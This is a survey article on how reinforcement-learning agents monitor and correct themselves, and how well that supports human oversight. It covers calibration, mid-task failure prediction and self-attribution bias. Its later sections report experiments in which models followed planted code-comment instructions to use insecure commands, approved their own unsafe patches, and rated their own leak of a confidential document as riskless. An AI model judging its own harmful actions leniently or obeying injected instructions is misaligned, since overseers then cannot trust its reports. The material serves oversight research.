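# Self-monitoring and self-correction in reinforcement learning agents as a basis for human oversight

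## What it means for a learning agent to monitor and correct itself

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earned more. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, described this as the problem of learning behaviour through trial and error in a dynamic environment. Developers have used the method to build strong board game players and robot controllers, and more recently to train language models that write and repair software with little supervision.

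An agent that works alone for an hour will sometimes make mistakes partway through. Self-monitoring is the agent's assessment of its own actions, progress or chance of success, and self-correction is any repair it then makes. Both matter to the agent's overseer, the person or team responsible for checking it and stepping in, because an agent that noticed and reported its own errors would need less watching. How reliably agents do this depends a good deal on how their developers trained them and what evidence of error they see.

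### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard picture, in which the agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent receives an observation, updates its *state* (an internal summary of the situation so far) and picks an *action*. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, usually a neural network. The environment then changes and sometimes gives a *reward*. A robot in a maze, for instance, sees only the corridor ahead, so its state has to include what it learned in earlier steps. It might receive a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing before. The full record of one attempt is a *trajectory*, and producing one is a *rollout*.

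The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole trajectory. Most formulations discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. This favours short routes. With γ at 0.99, an exit 15 steps away is worth 0.86 and one 17 steps away is worth 0.84. The *value* of a state is the total the agent can expect from that state onward under its current policy. Estimating value is already a rudimentary form of self-monitoring. If the robot's estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.3 after a left turn, either the turn was a mistake or the estimate is wrong.

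During training, a separate learning algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the parameters, which are the numbers inside the policy network. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into development, learning, evaluation and deployment. At deployment, the developers decide whether the agent goes on learning or keeps a fixed policy. A language-model agent normally keeps the same parameters for the length of a task, so when it corrects itself during the task, it has not learned anything in the training sense. The same policy picks a different next action because the record in its input now contains the mistake.

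### From language model to agent

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning for such models, the model reads a question, writes an answer and receives a score, and the episode ends. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast this with the agentic setting, where the model acts many times in an environment that it can only partly observe. It can write text, which changes nothing outside the conversation, or issue a tool call, which is specially marked output that a surrounding program executes, for example to run a search, edit a file or run tests. The model receives the result as new text, and the cycle of thought, action and observation repeats. Murphy notes that some of these actions may be irreversible.

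Software suits this kind of training because a machine can check the result. Developers run unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour of the software, and give a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not. Training is called outcome-based when only the final result earns reward. Scoring intermediate steps as well gives more frequent feedback but requires a reward model that is typically harder to learn. SWE-RL, an early system for repairing real software faults, used a simple rule as its reward. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the rule compared the model's patch with the known correct one, and the trained model solved 41.0 percent of a human-verified set of real bug reports.

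SWE-RL learned through group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each task the current policy makes a group of attempts, often about eight, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts to fix a bug pass the tests, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the passing attempts and lowers it for those in the failing ones. It also limits the credit given for a large change in one update. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out.

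GRPO applies a single number to the whole attempt, so an agent that made a mistake at step 3, recovered at step 20 and passed gets credit for the mistake as well as the recovery. Zhang and colleagues consider the problem of crediting the right steps in a long sequence largely unsolved. GRPO also omits the value network that older methods train alongside the policy, which saves memory but leaves the finished agent without a ready-made value estimate to consult. A pure pass-or-fail reward doesn't depend on what the agent says about its work, so a failed attempt that ends with "I could not fix this" scores 0, the same as one that ends with "Fixed".

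Researchers disagree about whether outcome-based training teaches models to check themselves. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes self-verification and reflection as appearing to emerge during training, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls them spontaneous. Murphy reports a different consensus, that the underlying model had already absorbed these patterns from its earlier training text and reinforcement learning amplified them. The evidence favours Murphy's account, because reflection did not appear when researchers applied reinforcement learning to a model that had not seen such patterns. On either account, the training favours self-checking only to the extent that it raises the pass rate, and keeping a supervisor informed does not raise it.

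### The loop on one example

Suppose a customer in California reports a bug to an online shop: "My discount code is valid until 31 May, but it stopped working that afternoon." The shop's server uses London time, so the code expired at midnight in London, which is 4 p.m. in California. A coding agent misreads the report and concludes that the expiry check is broken. It deletes the check, which makes the customer's code work again but also reactivates every expired code the shop has issued.

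To recover from this, the agent first has to *detect* that something is wrong. The sign may be obvious, such as a failing test, or subtle, such as the fact that a broken expiry check would not explain why the trouble began in the afternoon. Then the agent has to *pause*, which disrupts little while the change is still in a private copy of the software and achieves much less once the shop has put it live.

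Next, the agent has to *reassess* and judge how deep the error goes. It can fix a slip in the patch by changing a line, but if it misread the report, it needs to return to the state saved before the edit (rollback). If it cannot tell whose time zone applies, it can ask the shop's developer (escalation) or decline to make the change (abstention). To *correct* the error, it restores the expiry check, compares dates in the customer's time zone and adds a test for the Californian case. Finally, it has to *report*, telling the developer in its closing message that the first attempt removed the check, what replaced it and what remains uncertain. If the attempt failed altogether, the agent should say that too (failure disclosure).

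An agent can complete some of these steps without the others, and its usefulness to an overseer depends on which ones it completes. If it detects and reports an error but cannot repair it, the developer still knows where to look. An agent that repairs the error without reporting it gives the shop working software, but the developer will overestimate how well it reads bug reports. A success rate based on finished tasks would count only the second agent as successful.

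### Where the news of an error comes from

The agent in the shop could arrive at the same corrected patch by three routes, and they are evidence of quite different abilities.

The agent might correct itself with outside evidence. The shop's test suite may check that expired codes no longer work. When that test fails, the agent reads the error message and restores the check it removed. The agent doesn't have to suspect a mistake on its own, because the error message shows it one, but this works only if someone has written the test. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) lists other evidence of this type, including search results, proof assistants and known correct answers.

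In intrinsic self-correction, an agent finds and fixes its own error without outside evidence of it. For example, an agent that has misread a report might reread it, notice the word "afternoon" and reconsider. This is difficult because the same model that misread the report is checking the reading. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models at the time could not improve their reasoning this way, and recommended using external feedback where it was available.

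Newer measurements are more favourable, but they vary by task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without any feedback. On logic puzzles in which a proposed solution is easy to check, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 78.6 to 92.7 percent correct, and no model turned a right answer into a wrong one in more than 2.1 percent of cases. On the multiple-choice part of a hard reasoning benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse after revision, repairing 12.75 percent of its answers and spoiling 13.25 percent. It also did worse after revision in the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns and so was hardly detecting errors at all. These were not the strongest models of late 2026, and the most capable of the five gained less from revision on the reasoning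 questions, perhaps because it had already corrected itself while working out the first answer. A misread bug report probably has more in common with the reasoning questions than with the puzzles, since the report contains no formula to check a reading against.

Finally, a human can correct the agent. The developer reviews the patch and replies, "The expiry check was fine, look at the time zones." Retzlaff and colleagues describe people who monitor an agent and fix its errors in this way, and experts who forbid certain actions while the agent is still learning, as in early human-intervention training. Even an excellent repair made this way is no evidence that the agent would have noticed anything wrong on its own, though it does show that the developer was paying attention and that the agent can follow an instruction.

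### Why overseers want the loop

People cannot watch every step of a long task, and in practice many stop trying. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. Humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving each action to stepping in when something looked wrong, which requires knowing when to look.

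The tasks are also getting longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a person. In its original series, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The volume of work adds to the problem. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) mentions engineers who had agents handle 500 bug fixes independently, and a team leader who coached agents to treat human attention as scarce and to bring the hard trade-offs to a person.

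Suppose 25 of 500 such fixes are wrong and a reviewer has time to read 50. A reviewer who picked fixes at random would find two or three of the wrong ones on average. If the agent flagged every wrong fix and no others, the reviewer would find all 25 in half the available time.

Real flags fall short of that, and the important question is by how much. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the agent has some awareness of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also concedes that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions. The newest models give reason for caution too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Newsroom America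 reports that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding, and an agent needs judgment to assess its own reading of an ambiguous request.

An overseer can rely on an agent's flags only if they are accurate, timely and honest. False alarms use up the attention that flags are supposed to save, and failures the agent misses go out without review. Timing matters most for irreversible actions, where a warning afterwards helps least, though only 0.8 percent of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. Honesty means that the agent's reports match what it did and how it rated its chances. It matters because an overseer can't tell from the outside whether an agent sees no problem or is concealing one.

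### Calibration and AUROC

Accuracy is the easiest of these conditions to quantify. Suppose an agent finishes ten tasks, six of them successfully, and states how confident it is that it succeeded at each.

| Stated confidence (%) | 99 | 97 | 95 | 93 | 91 | 89 | 87 | 85 | 83 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | success | success | success | failure | success | success | success | failure | failure | failure |

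*Calibration* is the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at about 80 percent of the tasks for which it states 80 percent confidence. An agent with an average confidence of 90 percent and a success rate of 60 percent is badly overconfident. An overseer who relied on its stated confidence would expect it to fail at one task in ten, when it actually fails at four in ten.

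*AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The failures at 85, 83 and 81 rank below all six successes, so 18 pairs are in the right order. The failure at 93 ranks below only three successes, which adds 3 more. The AUROC is 21/24, or about 0.88.

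The agent's confidence is far too high, but its ranking is good. A reviewer with time for three tasks should read the three with the lowest scores, all of which are failures. A second agent that reported 60 percent on every task would match its success rate but have an AUROC of 0.5. The reviewer couldn't use its scores to choose tasks, and three random picks would include 1.2 failures on average. Subtracting 30 points from each of the first agent's scores would make its average confidence match its success rate without changing the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The failure scored at 93 percent would also keep its place in the order, so the reviewer would still miss it. If that task was the discount code, the shop would still be accepting every code it ever issued.

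## Whether an agent can tell during a task that it will fail

A warning is most useful during a task, when the developer can stop the shop's agent before it spends another hour building on its mistake. In 2026, several research groups measured how early such warnings become reliable. In most of their tests, signals taken halfway through a task predicted failure only slightly better than guessing.

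### Signals of trouble

The easiest signal to obtain is stated confidence. When prompted, the agent gives a number from 0 to 100 with each action, or the model gives one in a separate call. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it works even with commercial models that return only text.

Before writing each token, a language model internally assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p, measures the spread of those probabilities. If two tokens have a 50 percent chance each, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a 99 percent chance and the other 1 percent, it is 0.08 bits. *Perplexity* uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model went on to write. If each had a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Both measures reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about the task, and both may be low when an agent that has misread a bug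 report writes the wrong patch.

Another approach is to run the same task several times and see whether the answers agree. *Semantic entropy* groups answers that mean the same thing and measures the spread across the groups, so eight identical answers score 0 bits and eight different ones score 3. Eight runs take eight times the computation of one. The method also requires finished answers, so it can't warn of failure during a single attempt.

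Finally, a separate program can look for patterns across the whole trajectory. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) introduces a method for this called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It condenses the token probabilities of an attempt into 48 numbers, which describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it fluctuates within a step, its level at the start and end, and the length of the attempt. A logistic regression then multiplies each number by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability of success. The researchers chose a simple model because labelled trajectories are scarce, and with only 100 to 400 of them, neural networks made larger and more erratic errors.

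The method was scored partly by *expected calibration error*, which groups predictions into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and actual success rate in each band, weighted by the band's size. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the error fell from 0.454 for stated confidence to 0.102 for the method, and AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.706. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the error fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. The method had probably learned how rarely the agents succeed on these questions, but not much about which attempts would succeed.

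The weights also transfer unevenly to new tasks. A calibrator trained on short factual questions did as well on similar questions as one trained on them directly, but its calibration error on GPQA was 0.304. Zhang and colleagues trained another version on seven benchmarks and applied it to GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. It was better calibrated there than a version trained on GAIA, but worse at ranking attempts. All these scores are for finished trajectories, so they don't show how well the same patterns predict failure partway through a task.

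### Coding agents before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared estimates of success made before, during and after the work on a task. They gave GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. For each task, one agent wrote a patch and a second agent running on the same model, which could not run tests, estimated the chance of success. The second agent made one estimate after reading only the task and the existing code, three more after seeing 25, 50 and 75 percent of the work, and a last one after seeing the patch. The table gives the averages in percent.

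| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

Every model's estimates were far too high before and after the work. They fell during the work, and at the three-quarter mark Claude Opus 4.5's average was below its actual success rate. The drop was of little use for identifying failures, because confidence fell about equally on successful and failing attempts. Average confidence on successes stayed within about 5 points of average confidence on failures. Claude's confidence fell slightly further on successful attempts (46 points) than on failing ones (38 points).

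GPT-5.2-Codex's improved calibration could mislead an overseer. Its calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last of the three checks because its average estimate moved closer to the true success rate. But its AUROC was 0.53 at both checks, so stopping the attempts it doubted would have ended successful ones at nearly the same rate as failing ones. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by halfway, but this figure is rough because the model had only 22 successes.

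Seeing the finished patch didn't help either. For all three models, estimates made before any work ranked tasks slightly better than those made afterwards (0.64 against 0.55 for Claude), although the differences were within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewing agent from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent estimated a 45 percent chance of success beforehand because it could not look up the exact name of a browser setting. It raised the estimate to 82 percent after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed. The models also overrated each other's patches, so leniency towards their own can't fully explain the overconfidence.

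A different prompt, which told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate, reduced the overconfidence. On a task from the Open Library project, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch that later failed an 85 percent chance of success, because the line resembled its neighbours. The reviewer told to find bugs traced the data further, noticed that a later function would leave out the new field, and gave the patch 25 percent. Across all models, the share of failed patches given 70 percent or more fell from 72 to 45 percent, though each review cost about twice as much.

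As a reviewer, GPT-5.2-Codex only became more pessimistic, lowering its estimates by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones. A simple rescaling of its original estimates would have calibrated them better. Gemini and Claude seemed to get better at telling good patches from bad ones. Gemini lowered its estimates by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and Claude by 8 and 16, but with 100 tasks neither improvement was statistically significant.

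Telling agents to check their work also seems to have little effect on what they do during a task. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents scientific tasks with prompts that ranged from no mention of checking to an order not to submit without convincing evidence. The share of attempts in which the agent compared its answer with reference data rose only from 19 to 22 percent. Few real tasks come with a tool that scores answers against the correct solution, but when the agents had one, this share roughly tripled and they predicted their own scores much more accurately.

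Newer models judge unfinished coding work somewhat better. In *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), six GPT and Claude models read the three most recent steps of an attempt and estimated whether it would fail. The researchers compared attempts at points of similar cost, so that expense alone could not predict failure. GPT-5.6 Luna, judging its own attempts, had an AUROC of 0.60 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.64 on a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks. Claude Opus 5, judging attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the highest scores, 0.75 and 0.70.

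A score of 0.75 is enough to catch some failures. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 would have stopped 32 percent of the failing attempts and 4 percent of the successful ones. With its checks, each solved task would have cost 35 percent more. An overseer might accept that cost for a warning, but not as a way to save money. Liang and colleagues also trained a small monitor on the outcomes of past attempts. It cost far less, and its AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.62. With a threshold set in advance, it stopped 1 percent of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful attempts on SWE-bench Verified but 28 percent on SWE-bench Pro, so an overseer can't assume that a threshold that rarely stops successful attempts on one set of tasks will do the same on another.

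### Research agents and the last step

In agents that search the web, by contrast, confidence becomes informative very late. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models with publicly available weights: two sizes of Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. The agents answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam and from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which ask for facts that are hard to find online. Each agent attempted each question eight times and stated its confidence at every step.

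Stated confidence at completion had an average AUROC of 0.85. No signal averaged more than 0.60 halfway through the task, and all were below 0.70 at the 90 percent point. The token-probability measures did worse than stated confidence throughout, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better. The agents were also overconfident. Their average confidence at the halfway point was 77 percent, but their success rate was 31 percent.

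Suppose an overseer treats confidence below 80 percent as a warning of failure. Halfway through, 68 percent of attempts with the warning go on to fail, compared with 62 percent of all attempts. At completion, 95 percent of attempts with the warning are failures, but the warning catches only 46 percent of all failures. The halfway figures can only be calculated in hindsight, because nobody watching a live attempt knows when it is half done.

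Li and colleagues attribute the delay to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one example, the agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70 and then 65 percent. It switched to headmasters who had taught a Nobel laureate, at 60 percent, and then combined the clues, at 55 percent. That last search found the right man, and confidence rose to 95 percent. A rule to intervene when confidence was lowest would have interrupted the search that worked.

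Such switches are common. The researchers searched the trajectories for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one in 87 percent of BrowseComp attempts, with an average of 8.5 per attempt. Confidence just before the last switch was almost unrelated to whether the attempt succeeded, but confidence five steps after it was clearly related. Hard questions could produce this pattern by causing both more switches and worse estimates, so the researchers split GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by difficulty. On the hard questions, AUROC rose from 0.490 just before the last switch to 0.742 five steps after it, and the medium and easy groups showed similar increases.

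This makes path switching a plausible cause, but not the only one. Five steps after the last switch, the agent is also closer to the end and may already have found the answer, which would improve its estimates regardless of switching. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. With the main prompt, the agent estimated how likely the current step was to find useful information. With the two alternatives, it estimated whether the current path would lead to the right answer. The same late rise appeared with both alternatives, but none of the three prompts covered the chance of success after a possible change of course, so an agent could correctly judge its current path to be a dead end and still go on to succeed.

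Command-line tasks gave better early signals. On TerminalBench, three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. Commands that change files make it hard to start over, and the agents switched paths in only half of their attempts. But coding tasks don't always give a useful early signal, as the weak results on SWE-bench Pro show.

The researchers then compared two ways of acting on low confidence. The agent either paused mid-attempt to reflect and replan whenever its confidence fell below 80 percent, or finished the attempt and started again if its final confidence was below 90 percent, with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, starting again gave higher accuracy with both models tested and on all three benchmarks. Confidence is far more accurate at the end of an attempt, and waiting until then lets the agent abandon bad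 paths on its own. Waiting is suitable for web research because a failed search does no damage, but even an accurate warning at the end would be too late if the agent had already deleted a customer's data.

### Difficult tasks and failing attempts

Most of these AUROCs reflect both an agent's ability to tell that its current attempt is going badly and its ability to recognize tasks that agents usually fail. The difference matters because repeated attempts often end differently. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each set-up five times, and in 42 percent of set-ups the agent finished in some runs but not others.

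*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two tasks from Django, a web software project. An agent solved the first in nine attempts out of ten and the second in one out of ten. A predictor could ignore the attempts themselves and assign a 10 percent risk of failure to every attempt at the first task and 90 percent to every attempt at the second. Pairing each of the 10 successes with each of the 10 failures gives 100 pairs. The predictor correctly ranks the 81 that pair a success on the first task with a failure on the second. It ties on the 18 pairs from the same task, which count for half a point each, and gets the remaining pair wrong. Its AUROC is therefore 0.90 across the two tasks together, but 0.5 within each task, which is no better than chance.

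The same pattern holds on a large scale. In 80,036 coding attempts by three Llama-3 models, a predictor that used only how often each model failed each task had an AUROC of 0.945. Predictors that used the attempt itself did much worse once the researchers compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, with a *within-task* AUROC of 0.543 after five turns and 0.653 after twenty. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed at about 0.50, which is chance level, through the first twenty turns. In simulations with recorded attempts, stopping early became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. A less accurate predictor could still help a person choose which attempts to inspect more closely, but it would have to be better than chance.

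In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of agents' language models. The probes predicted failure from the first round of interaction, earlier than methods that watch only behaviour. Stopping the attempts they flagged saved computation and kept about 90 percent of those that would have succeeded. After a single round, though, there is much more information about the agent's task than about how this attempt will go. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested probes on repeated attempts at the same coding tasks, the early signal was weak.

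### Training confidence on the eventual outcome

Most of the models in these experiments had not been trained to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to do this. The agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked in three text environments: household chores in ALFWorld, adventure games in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. At every step it wrote an action and its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed.

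Training rewarded the confidence with the *Brier reward*:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is p, the agent receives 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and 1 − c² with probability 1 − p. The expected reward is therefore

p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

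The agent's statement affects only the last term, which is zero when c equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. If the true chance is 30 percent, stating 30 percent gives an average reward of 0.79, stating 0 gives 0.70 and stating 90 percent gives 0.43. A reward is called a *strictly proper scoring rule* if stating the true probability is always the single best choice. The simpler reward 1 − |c − Y| is not strictly proper. At a true chance of 30 percent, its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4c, so the agent would do best to state 0.

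An agent trained on the Brier reward alone could earn as much by failing predictably as by succeeding every time. If it states its true chance of success, p, its average reward is 1 − p(1 − p), which is the same at p = 0 as at p = 1. Adding the ordinary reward for success makes the expected total 1 + p², which always rises with p.

GRPO supplies the labels at no extra cost, because it already records which attempts in each group succeed. In Hathidara's live training there were six attempts per task, and every step took the outcome of its attempt as its Y. A step with a confidence of 20 percent in an attempt that later failed earned 0.96, and one with 90 percent earned 0.19. Apart from small terms for formatting and for the spread of the confidence values, the score for each step was

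advantage = (outcome − group's success rate) + (confidence reward − group's average confidence reward)

An earlier experiment trained the agent to predict the outcomes of recorded attempts, one per task. AUROC rose in all three environments, but much of the increase may have come from the agent learning that late steps are more likely to belong to failed attempts, which tend to run longer than successful ones. The table compares the agent's confidence with a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The last column shows what remained of the trained signal after removing what those two variables could predict.

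| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone | After training, with both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two of the three environments, an overseer could have predicted failure better by counting steps than by reading the trained agent's confidence. Training did add something, since the same correction left the untrained agent's confidence close to 0.5. The WebShop figures are the least certain, because they rest on only about 20 successful steps. The exact form of the reward mattered little in WebShop, probably because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Even 1 − |c − Y| gave an AUROC of 0.839, compared with 0.864 for the Brier reward.

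In the live experiment on ALFWorld, Hathidara trained the agent on its own attempts with four variants of the reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent solved about as many tasks as before. Its average confidence fell from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent, so much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare.

The ranking also improved. In the first three steps, where counting steps is useless, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10 percent of early steps with the highest confidence, between 56 and 66 percent belonged to successful attempts, up from 49 percent.

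This improvement came mainly from recognising hard tasks sooner. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But when Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, first-step confidence was no better than chance. Over the first three steps, the within-task AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it. No variant met Hathidara's preset standard for within-task improvement. Only 15 to 20 tasks had both successes and failures, so the study could have missed a small gain.

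The method helps explain this result. When all six attempts at a task fail, every step in the group gets the same label, and training lowers the agent's confidence on that task from the first step onward. The agent learns from such groups which tasks it fails, but not how a failing attempt differs from a successful one. Hathidara concludes that learning this difference will require training signals that contrast attempts at the same task.

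TextWorld provided weak evidence that the agent could learn to tell early in an attempt whether it would fail. Within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three, but the gain faded over the full attempt. A control agent that had learned only to write its confidence in the right format did about as well over the first three steps, so the confidence reward may not have caused the gain. The live results also come from a small model with one training run per variant, and larger models might learn more.

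For now, the evidence supports using an agent's trained confidence to choose which tasks it should attempt and which need a person from the start, but gives little support for using that confidence to decide when to interrupt a task. A developer at the online shop might learn that the agent often fails on bugs involving time zones, but would still have to read the patch to tell whether a particular attempt had failed.

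## How fairly models judge their own work

The developer at the online shop could ask the agent to review its patch before a person reads it. The agent might judge its own patch more leniently than someone else's. Researchers measure this leniency by keeping the work identical and changing only whether it appears to be the model's own.

The chat format lets experimenters test whether a model judges work differently when it is presented as the model's own. A language model receives a conversation as one long text, with special markers showing whether each passage came from the user or the model. An experimenter can put the same code patch, or the same wrong sum, in either place. Because the content is the same, it can't explain a change in the model's verdict.

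### Self-attribution bias

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models rated code patches and the risk of actions such as forwarding a confidential email, mostly on a scale from 0 to 10. In the *fresh-context* format, the patch or action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the *same-turn* format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in one response. In the *previous-turn* format, the patch appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

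*Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate work as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents that work as its own. All ten models showed it in at least some settings. On patches for real software bugs, fresh-context ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format because the bias raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones. The paper's text gives these figures for Claude Sonnet 4, but the caption of the matching plot describes GPT-5 rating its own code.

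The researchers also planted fake maintainers' notes in the code comments, with instructions to use unsafe practices such as insecure shell commands. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch was presented as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 for risk in a fresh context and 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it rated the code did not consistently reduce the bias.

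Telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect. In a fresh context, average ratings stayed within about half a point whether the prompt named the model itself as the author, named another model, or left the author out. The bias appeared when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own earlier output.

Self-attribution bias differs from *self-preference*, in which a model favours its own output when choosing among several. Self-preference can be harmless, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Earlier research also traced self-preference to familiarity, because a model assigns high probability to text like its own. Self-attribution bias is a difference between two ratings of the same output, so neither quality nor style can explain it. A fresh context removes the cue that causes self-attribution bias but leaves the text's style unchanged,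 so a model could still prefer its own patch to another model's.

### Why tests on other models' work overrate a self-monitor

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples that other models or people produced. Khullar and colleagues did this by inserting another model's patches into the conversation as if the monitor had written them. The AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats, so the monitor didn't show the bias it had shown toward its own patches. The prompt format alone therefore can't be the cause, and the models must be responding to something in output they generated themselves.

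Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 100 failing patches from other models, finds that it rates 95 of them below 6, and decides to block every patch rated below 6. In use, the monitor rates its own failing patches two points higher, so those that deserve a 4 or a 5 now pass. The test didn't reveal this because it included only other models' patches. The mistake is tempting because asking for a rating as a follow-up question is simple and takes less computation than using a fresh context. The computer can reuse the processing it has already done on the conversation.

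Tests on examples that a model did not produce sometimes reveal the bias. In a set of 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, which included phishing emails and fake virus warnings, ratings shifted even though the models had not chosen the actions. Finding no bias on such examples is still weak evidence that a model judges its own work fairly. The coding experiments were also simple, with one patch and one rating, and did not cover an agent that had worked on a problem for hours. The newest models in them, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, so the size of the bias in models from late 2026 is unknown.

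### The self-correction blind spot

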